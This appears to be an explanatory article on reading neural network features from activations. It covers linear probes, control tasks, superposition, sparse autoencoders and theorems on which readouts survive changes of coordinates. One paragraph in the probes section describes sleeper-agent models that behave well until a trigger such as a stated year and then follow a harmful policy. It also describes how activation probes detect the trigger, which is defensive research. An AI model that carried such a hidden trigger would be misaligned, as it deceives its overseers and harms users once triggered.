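# Whether a neural network's internal features can be read from its activations without knowing its architecture

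## Activations, features, and the methods that read them

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products, and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums. Engineers choose the layout of the layers and training sets the weights, but nobody writes down what the numbers inside the finished network stand for. Interpretability researchers try to find out. Two of their most common tools are the linear probe, which looks for a property the researcher names in advance, and the sparse autoencoder, which looks for recurring patterns without any labels. Both work on lists of numbers recorded from a running network, and neither takes a description of the network as an input. It is less settled how much a person must know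 about the network's layout to get trustworthy answers from these tools.

An activation is the vector of numbers that a given part of a network outputs for a given input. A network's architecture is the kinds of layers it has, their sizes and how they connect, but not its learned weights. A feature is, for now, some property such as "this text is in French". A readout is any function that maps activations to the value of a feature.

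### How networks produce activations

Transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, cut text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep one running vector for each token, the residual stream. Each layer has two parts. An attention module moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network in its own right, works on each position separately. Both parts take the residual stream as input and add their output back to it. For layer $\ell$, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write this as

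$$h' = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(h'),$$

leaving out some normalisation steps. At any depth, then, the residual stream is the token's starting vector plus everything that earlier parts have added. A researcher can record it after any layer and at any token, or record the output of a single attention module or MLP before the addition.

A recurrent network reads a sequence step by step and carries forward a fixed-size state. In the simplest design, the new state is $h_t = \tanh(U h_{t-1} + V x_t + b)$, where $x_t$ is the current input and $U$, $V$ and $b$ are learned. GRUs add gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much of the old state is kept at each step. State-space models such as Mamba use an update that is linear in the old state, with coefficients that depend on the current input. A recurrent network must fit whatever it retains about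 the first word of a paragraph into its state, whereas a transformer can access that word's vectors through attention.

An activation from either kind of network is stored the same way, as a row of numbers, often hundreds or thousands of them, with no record of what produced it.

### Features in two senses

Researchers use the word "feature" loosely. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition*: any function of the input, any property of the input that people can understand, and any property to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron (a single coordinate of an activation). They wrote with the last one in mind, though they admitted that it is slightly circular. Barez and colleagues define a feature more strictly, as a geometric structure in activation space that both predicts a concept and has a causal effect on how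 the network expresses it.

That last definition combines two conditions, and features often meet only one of them. A decodable feature is a property of the input that some function can recover from the activations, while a used feature is a variable that the network's own later computation depends on. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) describes a strong assumption behind much probing work, that a network represents a property if and only if a trained classifier can consistently predict it from the activations. Work that relies on this assumption treats decodable features as if the network used them.

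If an activation preserves the whole input, a sufficiently powerful readout with enough training data can recover anything computable from that input, including things the network never computes. A claim that a feature is decodable therefore means little unless it specifies the family of readouts allowed. Activations can also retain information from earlier processing that no later layer uses. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews a 2023 experiment by Gurnee and colleagues on single neurons that detect French text in the Pythia family of language models. Removing one such neuron raised the prediction error by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters but by only 0.2% in a model with 6.9 billion, so the larger model can barely depend on a neuron that detects French well.

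Finding out whether a network uses a feature takes an intervention, that is, a change made to an activation while the network runs. One version, amnesic probing, starts from the direction $w$ along which a probe reads the feature and removes that component:

$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w.$$

With $w = (1, 0)$, the activation (3, 4) becomes (0, 4), and the rest of the network runs on the changed activation. If performance drops, the removed information mattered to that behaviour. If performance doesn't drop, the result is less conclusive because, as Barez and colleagues point out, the network may hold a second copy of the same information or reach the answer by another route. The removal can also damage neighbouring features, which makes a drop harder to interpret.

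Shi and colleagues make a finer distinction between six claims of increasing strength. The first is that an activation carries some information about a feature. The second is that a specified kind of readout recovers the feature's value accurately. The third is that a method has found the direction along which the network stores the feature. The fourth is that replacing the activation with a reconstruction preserves the network's behaviour. The fifth is that changing the feature changes behaviour through the expected pathway. The sixth is that an account built from features correctly predicts what happens in cases it was not fitted to. Evidence for one claim does not carry over to the next. For example, a readout can return accurate values while the directions that generated the activations remain ambiguous.

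### Four levels of knowledge

"Without knowing the architecture" can describe four different situations, which vary in what the researcher has to hand.

- Level 1: only activation vectors, each paired with the input that produced it. The researcher cannot tell whether a vector came from the third layer or the thirtieth, or from a transformer or a recurrent network.
- Level 2: also where and when each vector was recorded, meaning the layer, the component, and the token position or time step.
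- Level 3: also what kind of component reads the vectors next, for instance an attention head or a linear output layer. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022), in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, rely on this knowledge when they give a probe the same form as the component it stands in for.
- Level 4: also the weights, or the ability to run the network. Interventions belong here.

Even level 1 requires all the vectors to come from the same place in the same network, or at least from places whose coordinates mean the same thing, because a readout assigns a fixed weight to each coordinate. Someone with a mix of vectors from several layers would have to sort them before either method could work well.

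The levels also limit what a result can establish. Recordings alone can show that a feature is decodable and correlates with certain outputs, but not that the outputs depend on it.

### Linear probes

For a yes-or-no property, a linear probe computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-u}}.$$

The dot product $w \cdot h$ is a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates, $b$ is an offset, and the sigmoid function $\sigma$ converts the total to a probability between 0 and 1. To build a probe for French, a researcher collects thousands of sentences labelled French or not French, runs them through the network with its weights frozen, and records one activation for each. An optimiser then adjusts $w$ and $b$ until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. The researcher measures the probe's accuracy on sentences that were not used to fit it. For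 a property with many values, such as a word's part of speech, the probe has one weight vector per value, and the softmax function converts the scores to probabilities.

Alain and Bengio introduced the method under this name in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). In their experiments, the classes became easier to separate linearly with each deeper layer. One argument for keeping probes linear is that a classifier's final layer is usually linear. Another is that a simple probe has less capacity to compute the answer itself.

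A held-out test does not remove the second worry. It exposes a probe that has memorised its training sentences, but the same words appear in both the training and test sentences. A probe that identifies words from their activations and has memorised a part of speech for each, such as "noun" for "dog", will score well on parts of speech even if the activations contain no grammatical information.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check. For every word in the vocabulary they drew one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random, matching how often each tag occurs in real text, and gave every occurrence of the word that tag. No rule of grammar produces these labels. A probe can get them right only by identifying the word from its vector and remembering the arbitrary tag, so accuracy on this control task shows how much the probe can memorise.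 Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. They applied it to ELMo, a recurrent language model that reads sentences in both directions, using activations from its first layer. (Knowing the layer puts their experiment at level 2, though the probes themselves see only vectors.)

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Part-of-speech accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
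|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes scored almost the same on the real task, but the large MLP memorised most of the vocabulary on the control task, so its extra tenth of a point is almost no evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the hidden layer helped, but dropout, then the usual way to restrain a probe, did not do so reliably. Linear probes scored slightly higher on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6), but the control task showed that they were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which would help a probe that memorises.

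*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises how control tasks are built. "Love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag. The best possible solution is therefore to memorise each word's tag and guess the most frequent tag for unfamiliar words, which makes the control a somewhat unnatural counterpart to the real task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) casts doubt on the premise that control accuracy measures only the probe. Control accuracy dropped substantially when the trained network was replaced with one with random weights, so the activations contribute to it as well. Selectivity is best read as a baseline for one probe on one set of activations, and is a poor way to rank probes independently of the activations they read.

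It is still used in that role, with controls suited to the data. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports results for probes on a transformer and on Mamba for sequence tasks such as parity, where the probe must recover whether a running count is odd or even. The control keeps each sequence of labels intact but pairs it with the wrong input. On parity, the control probes scored between 0.498 and 0.502, which is chance, and the real probes scored between 0.9997 and 1.000. The lowest real score, 0.938, came from the transformer on a task about reordering three objects, where guessing from position alone gives 0.177. Memorisation cannot explain gaps this large in either architecture.

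*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) includes a second recent control relevant to the levels of knowledge. Its probes separate hidden states labelled as successes from those labelled as failures in two language models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Some positions in the text have higher success rates than others, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes score higher than the control, by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA and 0.263 for Qwen, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Fitting these probes requires only level 1 knowledge, but noticing the shortcut and building the control both require knowing each vector's position in the text.

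Barez and colleagues recommend reporting control baselines, using the least expressive probe that works, and treating a probe's success as a hypothesis to test by intervention. They also describe a case where decodability is enough, which is detecting when a "sleeper agent" has been triggered. A sleeper agent is a model that behaves well until a trigger appears, such as a statement that the year is 2024, and then follows a harmful policy. A detector can use any information in the activations that distinguishes triggered inputs, whether or not it explains the behaviour. In 2024 MacDiarmid and colleagues computed a direction by taking the difference between average activations on contrasting prompts, such as a question about whether the model is doing something dangerous answered "yes" or "no". Projecting new activations onto that direction separated triggered from untriggered inputs with a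 score above 0.99, where 0.5 is chance.

### Superposition and a worked example

Many neurons in real networks respond to several unrelated things, although the simplest storage scheme would give each feature its own neuron. One proposed explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap. A space of $n$ dimensions can hold at most $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with $n$. If few features are active at once, the overlaps seldom cause problems.

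Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks can store more features than they have dimensions. They trained a network to compress five features of differing importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When all the features were usually active, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, as a pentagon. That large language models do the same is still a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues note that neurons with several meanings can arise in other ways, including when a network has more neurons than it needs.

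Three features in two dimensions are enough to see how reading works and where it breaks. Let the features point in directions 120 degrees apart:

$$w_1 = (1,\ 0), \quad w_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.866), \quad w_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.866).$$

An activation is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature, and strengths are never negative. If only feature two is active, at strength 2, the activation is (−1, 1.732). The readout takes the dot product of the activation with each direction, which gives −1, 2 and −1, and then applies the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is (0, 2, 0), which matches the feature strengths exactly. Shi and colleagues use the same arrangement to show that this works for any single active feature at any strength, because the ReLU removes the negative cross-talk in the other features' readouts.

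Now suppose features one and two are both active at strength 1. The activation is (0.5, 0.866), the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, and the readout returns (0.5, 0.5, 0). It identifies the right features but at half their true strength. This happens because of interference, in which each active feature subtracts half its own strength from the reading of the other. The error is worse when the strengths are unequal. For true values (2, 0.5, 0), the readout returns (1.75, 0, 0) and misses the weaker feature entirely.

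The information is not necessarily lost, though. The three directions sum to zero, so adding the same amount to all three strengths does not change the activation, and this is the only ambiguity. A readout that searches for the smallest non-negative strengths consistent with (0.5, 0.866) finds (1, 1, 0), the correct answer. No readout can distinguish all three features being active at equal strength from none being active, because both give the activation (0, 0).

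A linear probe has an easier task here because it only has to detect whether a feature is present. For example, a probe for feature one could be $p = \sigma(8h_1 - 2)$, where $h_1$ is the first coordinate and every active feature has strength 1. If feature one is active alone, $h_1$ is 1 and the probability is 0.998. If one other feature is also active, $h_1$ falls to 0.5 and the probability to 0.88. When feature one is absent, $h_1$ is zero or negative and the probability is at most 0.12. The probe is wrong only when all three features are active.

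A purely linear readout has more difficulty recovering a feature's strength, as a still smaller example from Shi and colleagues shows. Two independent features, each active with probability $p$, share a single number, $h = f_1 - f_2$. The best weighted sum plus offset explains exactly half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. A ReLU readout explains $1 - p/(1-p)$ of it, which is about 95% when $p$ is 0.05. A low score from one family of readouts is therefore weak evidence that a feature is absent, since a researcher who tried only linear regression here would wrongly conclude that the network had preserved both features poorly.

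### Sparse autoencoders

In the example above the three directions were given. In a trained network nobody knows them, or how many there are. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to learn them from unlabelled activations. It has an encoder, which turns an activation $h$ into a longer list of strengths $z$, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from $z$:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d\, z + b_d.$$

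Each column of $W_d$ is an atom, a direction that the autoencoder may use as a building block, and the atoms together form the dictionary. Training adjusts all four sets of parameters to minimise

$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i .$$

The squared error favours accurate rebuilding, while the penalty, whose weight $\lambda$ the researcher chooses, encourages the use of few atoms at low strength. Atoms normally have length 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty with no gain in sparsity by halving every $z_i$ and doubling the length of every atom. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes this design, with a ReLU and a penalty on the sum of strengths, for activations of language models such as Pythia-70M.

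The three-feature example shows why the penalty helps. With $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ in both the encoder and decoder and the offsets set to zero, the encoder maps the activation (−1, 1.732) to $z = (0, 2, 0)$. The decoder then rebuilds the activation perfectly, and the penalty is $2\lambda$. A dictionary whose atoms point in the positive and negative directions along the coordinate axes could also rebuild it perfectly, but would need two atoms at strengths 1 and 1.732, for a penalty of $2.732\lambda$. When features mostly occur one at a time, the true directions give the smaller penalty. The argument weakens when features occur together. For the activation (0.5, 0.866), a single extra atom pointing that way gives a penalty of $\lambda$, while features one and two at their true strengths give $2\lambda$. Merging features into one atom like this is one of several known ways a dictionary can go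 wrong.

The penalty also lowers the estimated strengths. If a single atom of length 1 accounts for a feature of true strength $s$, the cost of an estimate $z$ is $(s - z)^2 + \lambda z$, which is smallest at $z = s - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, a feature of strength 2 reads as 1.9, and one of strength 0.1 reads as 0. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) calls this systematic underestimate shrinkage. Its gated design chooses which atoms to use in one step and estimates their strengths in another, and applies the penalty only to the first. On language models of up to 7 billion parameters, this design needed about half as many active atoms for a comparable reconstruction.

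The TopK variant drops the penalty altogether. Its encoder computes a score for every atom, keeps the $k$ largest, and sets the others to zero. Gao and colleagues studied it in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), and *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives a typical recent form,

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_e(h - b_d) + b_e\big),$$

with $k = 64$ for the models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. The researcher now sets the number of active atoms directly, and nothing pushes their strengths down. Interference is another matter: with the same encoder as before, TopK with $k = 2$ still reads features one and two as (0.5, 0.5, 0).

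A dictionary is trained only on activation vectors, and its atoms have no labels. To interpret an atom after training, researchers collect the inputs on which it is most active and look for what they have in common. Automated pipelines now exist for this.

Dictionaries have grown to 16 million atoms for GPT-4 and 34 million for Claude 3 Sonnet, according to Shi and colleagues. Of the 34 million, roughly 12 million were ever active. They caution that these figures measure the size of the fitted dictionary, not the number of features in the network. No dictionary variant is best on every measure. According to Barez and colleagues, the main open collections for models above 10 billion parameters, Gemma Scope and its 2025 successor Gemma Scope 2, use the JumpReLU variant, in which each atom stays at zero below a learned threshold.

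The sparse autoencoder algorithm needs only level 1, but using it in practice draws on more than that. Barez and colleagues match the tool to the place of recording, with ordinary autoencoders for the residual stream and transcoders for MLPs. A transcoder is a related tool that learns the map from the MLP's input to its output, because a single dictionary cannot span the nonlinearity between them. Choosing between the two requires knowing which kind of component is being recorded. Barez and colleagues also warn that most of the evidence on autoencoder variants comes from the Llama and Gemma families, which are transformers, and that nobody has established how far it generalises to other families.

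### What the two methods discard

Both methods treat a set of activations as a collection of points in space. The order in which the network produced them does not affect the fitted result, apart from the randomness of training. Much of the coordinate system does not affect it either.

Suppose someone shuffles the coordinates of every activation in the same way, so that the fifth number becomes the first, and so on. A probe retrained on the shuffled data can shuffle its weights to match and give the same answers as before. Rotation works in the same way. If a rotation $R$ turns every activation $h$ into $Rh$, the probe with weights $Rw$ has the same scores, since $(Rw) \cdot (Rh) = w \cdot h$. In the three-feature example, a quarter turn moves the activation (−1, 1.732) to (−1.732, −1) and the direction $w_2$ to (−0.866, −0.5), and their dot product is still 2. An autoencoder can rotate its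 encoder and its atoms along with the data. The strengths $z$, the penalty and the lengths of the atoms stay the same, and so does the squared error, because rotation preserves distances. (Two training runs can still end in different dictionaries, but they do that on unrotated data too.)

For some activations, a method loses nothing by ignoring the coordinate axes. Elhage and colleagues note that applying an invertible linear transformation to a network's word embeddings, and undoing it in the weights that follow, gives an identical model with completely different coordinates. The axes therefore have no special meaning, and the embeddings are said to have a non-privileged basis. They say the same is true of the residual stream. Inside an MLP, the axes do matter, because a function such as ReLU acts on each coordinate separately, which encourages features to align with them. This information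 about the architecture is available from level 3 upwards, but ordinary probes and autoencoders don't use it. A sparse probe, which is restricted to a handful of coordinates, does depend on the axes, so its results are unchanged by shuffling the coordinates but generally not by rotating them.

Stretching a coordinate affects the two methods differently. Suppose the second coordinate of every activation is multiplied by 10. Dividing a linear probe's second weight by 10 reproduces all its earlier scores, so a probe fitted without a penalty on large weights can do as well as before. If the fitting includes such a penalty, as it often does, the stretched coordinate can have the same effect on the score with a smaller weight, and therefore a smaller penalty, so the fitted probe may change.

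An autoencoder could compensate in the same way and return the same strengths, but its training would no longer favour that solution. Before the stretch, the three example directions all have length 1, so leaving out any one feature, active at strength 1, adds 1 to the squared error. Afterwards, $w_1$ is still (1, 0), but $w_2$ and $w_3$ are (−0.5, 8.66) and (−0.5, −8.66). Leaving out feature one still adds 1 to the squared error, while leaving out feature two or three adds about 75. A dictionary with too few atoms for all the features will now leave out feature one, even though the inputs and features are the same. The stretch also changes the angles, so that features two and three, once 120 degrees apart, point in almost opposite directions, and feature one is nearly at right angles to both.

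The transformation in Elhage and colleagues' argument can be a stretch as well as a rotation. If the following weights undo the stretch, the original and stretched networks give the same output for every input. The exception is a transformer with a normalisation step between the stretch and the weights that undo it, because normalisation depends on the overall length of the vector and so prevents exact cancellation. An unpenalised linear probe would do equally well on both networks, but an autoencoder with a limited dictionary could find different features in them.

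## What the mathematics says activations can determine

Two networks can behave identically even when one's activations are a stretched version of the other's. Recorded activations therefore reflect both the information a network holds and the form in which it holds it. Researchers can learn little about any particular network from theorems about the information, because those theorems make few assumptions. Theorems about the form are more useful, but each depends on an assumption about the architecture, the readout or the features.

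### Information preservation

An unrestricted readout can recover every property of an input from a layer's activation if and only if the layer is injective, meaning that no two different inputs produce the same activation.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* puts this argument in terms of information. Let $S$ be a sentence, $T$ a property such as the part of speech of one of its words, and $R$ the network's activations for the sentence. The entropy $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about $T$ in bits, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows $R$. The difference is the mutual information,

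$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R).$$

A function of a variable cannot carry more information about $T$ than the variable itself (the data-processing inequality). The activations $R$ are a function of the sentence $S$, so $I(T;R) \le I(T;S)$. If the network is injective, the sentence is also a function of the activations, so $I(T;S) \le I(T;R)$ and the two are equal.

This holds for untrained networks as well as trained ones. A perfect probe would measure how well sentences determine their own grammar, and would give the same result for every injective network. The argument also reverses the usual advice to keep probes small. A probe's average prediction loss cannot fall below $H(T \mid R)$, so subtracting that loss from $H(T)$ gives a lower bound on the mutual information. The probe with the lowest loss gives the tightest bound, however large it is. Hewitt and Liang had asked whether an accurate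 probe has found structure in the activations or has merely learned the task, but the two are equivalent in terms of mutual information.

The 2020 argument assumed injectivity for BERT, a transformer, because there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many vectors. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves it for decoder-only transformers, in which each position can draw only on the tokens up to that point. For any two different prompts, the squared distance between their final activations at the last token is a function of the network's weights. If the network's components are real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes them near every point, this distance is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume, just as a curve has no area. A single choice of weights that makes the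 distance nonzero rules out the first case. If the prompts differ in their last token, some weights pass that token's embedding straight through to the end. If they first differ earlier, some weights make an attention head copy the differing token to the last position.

A randomly initialised network therefore has probability zero of giving the two prompts the same activations. The probability stays at zero after any finite number of training steps, because a step of gradient descent cannot flatten a region of weight space that has volume into one that has none.

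The proof requires a finite vocabulary, a maximum prompt length and smooth activation functions such as GELU or tanh, so it does not cover ReLU, which has a corner at zero. Two tokens with identical embeddings would cause collisions, but random initialisation has probability zero of producing such a pair. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in billions of comparisons on six language models, and the smallest distances were far above their threshold of $10^{-6}$.

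Rounding is a more serious exception, because real networks store numbers with limited precision. An activation with 768 coordinates of 16 bits each has 12,288 bits. Specifying an arbitrary prompt of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 15,600 bits. There are more such prompts than possible activations, so some prompts must produce the same activation. Even so, billions of comparisons would be very unlikely to find such a pair.

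The theorem also covers only one architecture. Someone at level 1 cannot know whether it applies. (Nikolaou and colleagues do recover prompts from activations in practice, but by running the network on candidate tokens, which takes level 4.)

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* shows that knowing a perfect readout exists is also of limited practical help. The paper compares a multilingual version of BERT with fastText, which gives each word a single vector regardless of context, on part-of-speech tagging in eleven languages. If BERT's activations identify the whole sentence, they must contain at least as much information about the tags as the fastText vectors. Yet the probe on BERT does better in only five of the eleven languages. In English it leaves 0.23 bits of uncertainty per word, compared with 0.39 for the probe on fastText, but in Turkish it leaves 0.36 bits, compared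 with 0.23. The probes were deep networks, each the best of 50 attempts, so they probably did not lack capacity. They had too few training sentences to learn how to extract the information. The paper ends by urging researchers to define how easy a property is to extract, instead of asking whether the information is present.

### Information that a limited readout can use

A definition of this kind already existed. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, measure information relative to a chosen family $\mathcal V$ of readouts, each of which takes an activation $x$ and returns probabilities for the possible values $y$ of a property. Their measure starts from the smallest average loss that any member of the family can achieve:

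$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal V} \mathbb E\big[-\log f[x](y)\big].$$

$H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid \varnothing)$ is the smallest loss for the same family when it must predict without seeing the activation. The $\mathcal V$-information is the improvement that the activation brings:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X).$$

The family must include predictors that ignore the activation, so $\mathcal V$-information is never negative. If $\mathcal V$ contains every function, $\mathcal V$-information is ordinary mutual information. If it contains only linear predictors with Gaussian errors of a fixed size, $\mathcal V$-information is the share of variance explained, $R^2$, times the variance of $Y$. The linear score of one half in the earlier example, where two features shared one number, was a measure of this kind.

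The usable information in an activation depends on the family of readouts allowed. Suppose an activation holds two independent bits, $h = (a, b)$, each equal to $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the property is whether $a = b$. The activation determines the property, so their mutual information is 1 bit. For a linear probe, however, the $\mathcal V$-information is 0 bits. The two matching points, $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, lie at opposite corners of a square, so no straight line separates them from the other two, and the probe can do no better than answer 0.5 every time. A readout that can multiply coordinates recovers the full bit from the product $ab$, which is $+1$ exactly when the bits match.

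If another layer computes $ab$ and stores it as a coordinate, the mutual information is unchanged, but the linear $\mathcal V$-information rises from 0 to 1 bit. The data-processing inequality does not hold for $\mathcal V$-information, which Xu and colleagues count as an advantage. An encrypted message has as much mutual information with its subject as the plain text does, but decrypting it helps a reader. Similarly, a network's layers can make properties that are hard to extract available to a simple readout. This is how Alain and Bengio's classes could become easier to separate with depth even though no layer can add information about the input.

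$\mathcal V$-information is also easier to estimate than mutual information, which is hard to estimate for vectors with many coordinates. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the estimation error that depends on the complexity of the family and typically shrinks with the square root of the number of labelled examples. For linear predictors with bounded weights, four times as much data halves the bound.

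Different kinds of readout also need layers of different widths. According to Shi and colleagues, a single linear map that recovers every combination of active features needs a width nearly quadratic in the number of features active at once. A search for sparse solutions can succeed with a width linear in that number, up to a logarithmic factor. With 20 active features, and ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the linear map needs about 400 dimensions and the sparse search about 20.

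All of this is available at level 1, but the theory does not specify the family. A researcher at level 3 could base the family on the component that reads the activations next, as Pimentel and colleagues do with a probe structured like an attention head. Another approach starts from the range of coordinates a network could use.

### Networks with identical outputs

Most language models end in a linear head, a matrix $\Lambda$ with one row for each token in the vocabulary. The head multiplies the final hidden state by $\Lambda$ to give one score per token. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) ask how much the hidden states of two networks can differ if the networks always give the same scores.

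Let the two networks have final states $h(x)$ and $h_*(x)$ of the same width $d$, with heads $\Lambda$ and $\Lambda_*$. Assume that both heads have rank $d$, meaning that each contains $d$ linearly independent rows, and that the states of the first network span the whole $d$-dimensional space. If $\Lambda_* h_*(x) = \Lambda h(x)$ for every input, there is exactly one invertible matrix $A$ such that

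$$h_*(x) = A^{-\top} h(x), \qquad \Lambda_* = \Lambda A^{\top}.$$

To prove this, we choose $d$ tokens whose rows in $\Lambda$ are independent. Their rows in $\Lambda_*$ must be independent too, since otherwise some combination of the scores would always be zero in the second network but not in the first. We stack the two sets of rows into square matrices $M$ and $M_*$. Because the two networks' scores are equal, $M_* h_*(x) = M h(x)$, so $h_*(x) = M_*^{-1} M\, h(x)$, where $M_*^{-1} M$ is the same for every input.

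For an example in two dimensions, let $A$ be the matrix that halves the first coordinate. The first network has the state $h = (1, 2)$ and a head with rows $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$, so its scores are 1, 2 and 3. The second network has the state $(2, 2)$ and rows $(0.5, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.5, 1)$, which give the same scores. A probe with weights $(1, -1)$ returns $-1$ on the first state. On the second state, the same weights return 0, but the matching probe, $(0.5, -1)$, returns $-1$ again.

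If the heads also add a bias to each score, the states may differ by a constant shift as well, so the relation becomes an affine map. Shifting the second state by $(3, 0)$ gives $(5, 2)$, and the probe $(0.5, -1)$ then returns $-1$ only with an offset of $-1.5$. Lee and Kondor prove a similar result for networks that agree only on output probabilities, under slightly stronger conditions on the heads.

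The theorem places no conditions on what comes before the linear head, so it holds across architectures that share this component. A transformer and a recurrent network with identical scores would have final states that differ only by such a map, and every linear probe on one would have an exact counterpart on the other. But the researcher has to know that the vectors come from the last layer and feed into a linear head, which is level 3 knowledge.

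Separately trained models do not have identical scores, so Lee and Kondor prove an approximate version. If the mean squared difference between the two score vectors is at most $\varepsilon^2$, some linear map takes one set of states to the other with a mean squared error of at most $\varepsilon^2/\sigma^2$, where $\sigma$ is the smallest singular value of the second head, the smallest factor by which it stretches any direction. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, the root-mean-square error is at most 0.2. With $\sigma = 0.01$ the bound is 10, which may be larger than the states. Two models can produce nearly the same outputs even when their states differ widely along directions that the head shrinks to almost nothing.

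In earlier layers, however, identical behaviour doesn't guarantee that a linear probe will find the same features in two networks. Consider two networks that process the bits $a$ and $b$, each $\pm 1$. A middle layer of the first stores $(a, b)$, while the same layer of the second stores $(a, ab)$. Each pair determines the other, because $b = a \cdot ab$, so later layers can produce identical outputs from either. But no affine map turns the first set of activations into the second. A linear probe for $b$ is perfect on the first network and at chance on the second, and the results are reversed for the property $a = b$. Lee and Kondor acknowledge that middle layers may have weaker, richer or only approximate symmetries, and leave these to future work.

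### Probes that survive a change of coordinates

At least at the final layer, we cannot tell from a network's outputs whether its activations use one set of coordinates or any affine transformation of it. Lee and Kondor conclude that a family of probes should be stable under affine maps: for each probe in the family, there should be another that gives the same scores on the transformed activations as the first gives on the originals. Otherwise a feature could seem accessible in one network and inaccessible in another network with the same outputs.

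They also want probes to be shallow, which they define as forming a finite-dimensional linear space of continuous functions. This means a fixed number of coefficients specifies each probe, and any weighted sum of two probes is also in the family. They prove that the only non-trivial families meeting both demands are those consisting of all polynomials in the coordinates up to some fixed degree. Degree 1 gives linear probes with an offset, degree 2 adds squares and products of pairs of coordinates, and so on.

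This is a reason to use linear probes that does not assume networks store features linearly. The theorem also excludes some common alternatives, such as probes restricted to a few chosen products of coordinates, because a rotation turns those products into sums of many others. In one test, Lee and Kondor applied 20 random affine maps to 64-dimensional data. A full quadratic probe, carried over by formula without retraining, reproduced its original scores to within about $10^{-11}$. A probe limited to the 50 products that had mattered most in the original coordinates fell to an $R^2$ of $-18.3$, far worse than always guessing the mean.

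However, the result depends on how "shallow" is defined. A small MLP probe with a fixed number of hidden units is stable under affine maps, because its first layer can absorb them. It fails only the other requirement, because the sum of two such probes generally needs twice as many hidden units. Someone who limits a probe's capacity by counting units, as Hewitt and Liang did, can accept the symmetry argument and still use an MLP.

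The number of coefficients in a polynomial probe grows quickly with its degree. For an activation with 1,000 coordinates, a linear probe has 1,001 coefficients, a quadratic one 501,501, and a cubic one about 168 million. Lee and Kondor therefore also use products of a few learned weighted sums, a restriction that is preserved under linear changes of coordinates.

They first tested the hierarchy on cases where the required degree is known. With the two-bit example embedded in 64 dimensions, linear probes scored 0.501 and quadratic probes 1.000, where 0.5 is chance. They then tested whether a readout could detect that a subject and a verb agree in number. Agreement depends on a product of properties of the two tokens, since singular must go with singular and plural with plural. They trained 30 linear probes for grammatical properties, recorded each probe's scores at both tokens, and fitted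 a second readout that took the resulting 60 scores as input. On Pythia-410M, a linear second readout scored 0.755, a full quadratic one 0.872, and a single product of two weighted sums 0.955. The full quadratic overfitted, scoring at least 0.995 on its training data. A readout can fail because it is too simple or because it has more parameters than the data can determine, and here they could choose the right form because they knew that agreement depends on a product.

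Lee and Kondor go on to use shared coordinates to carry probes from one model to another.

### When activations determine a dictionary

Without labels, a sparse autoencoder can learn only from the arrangement of the activations. A dictionary is identifiable if that arrangement determines its atoms, up to their order and length.

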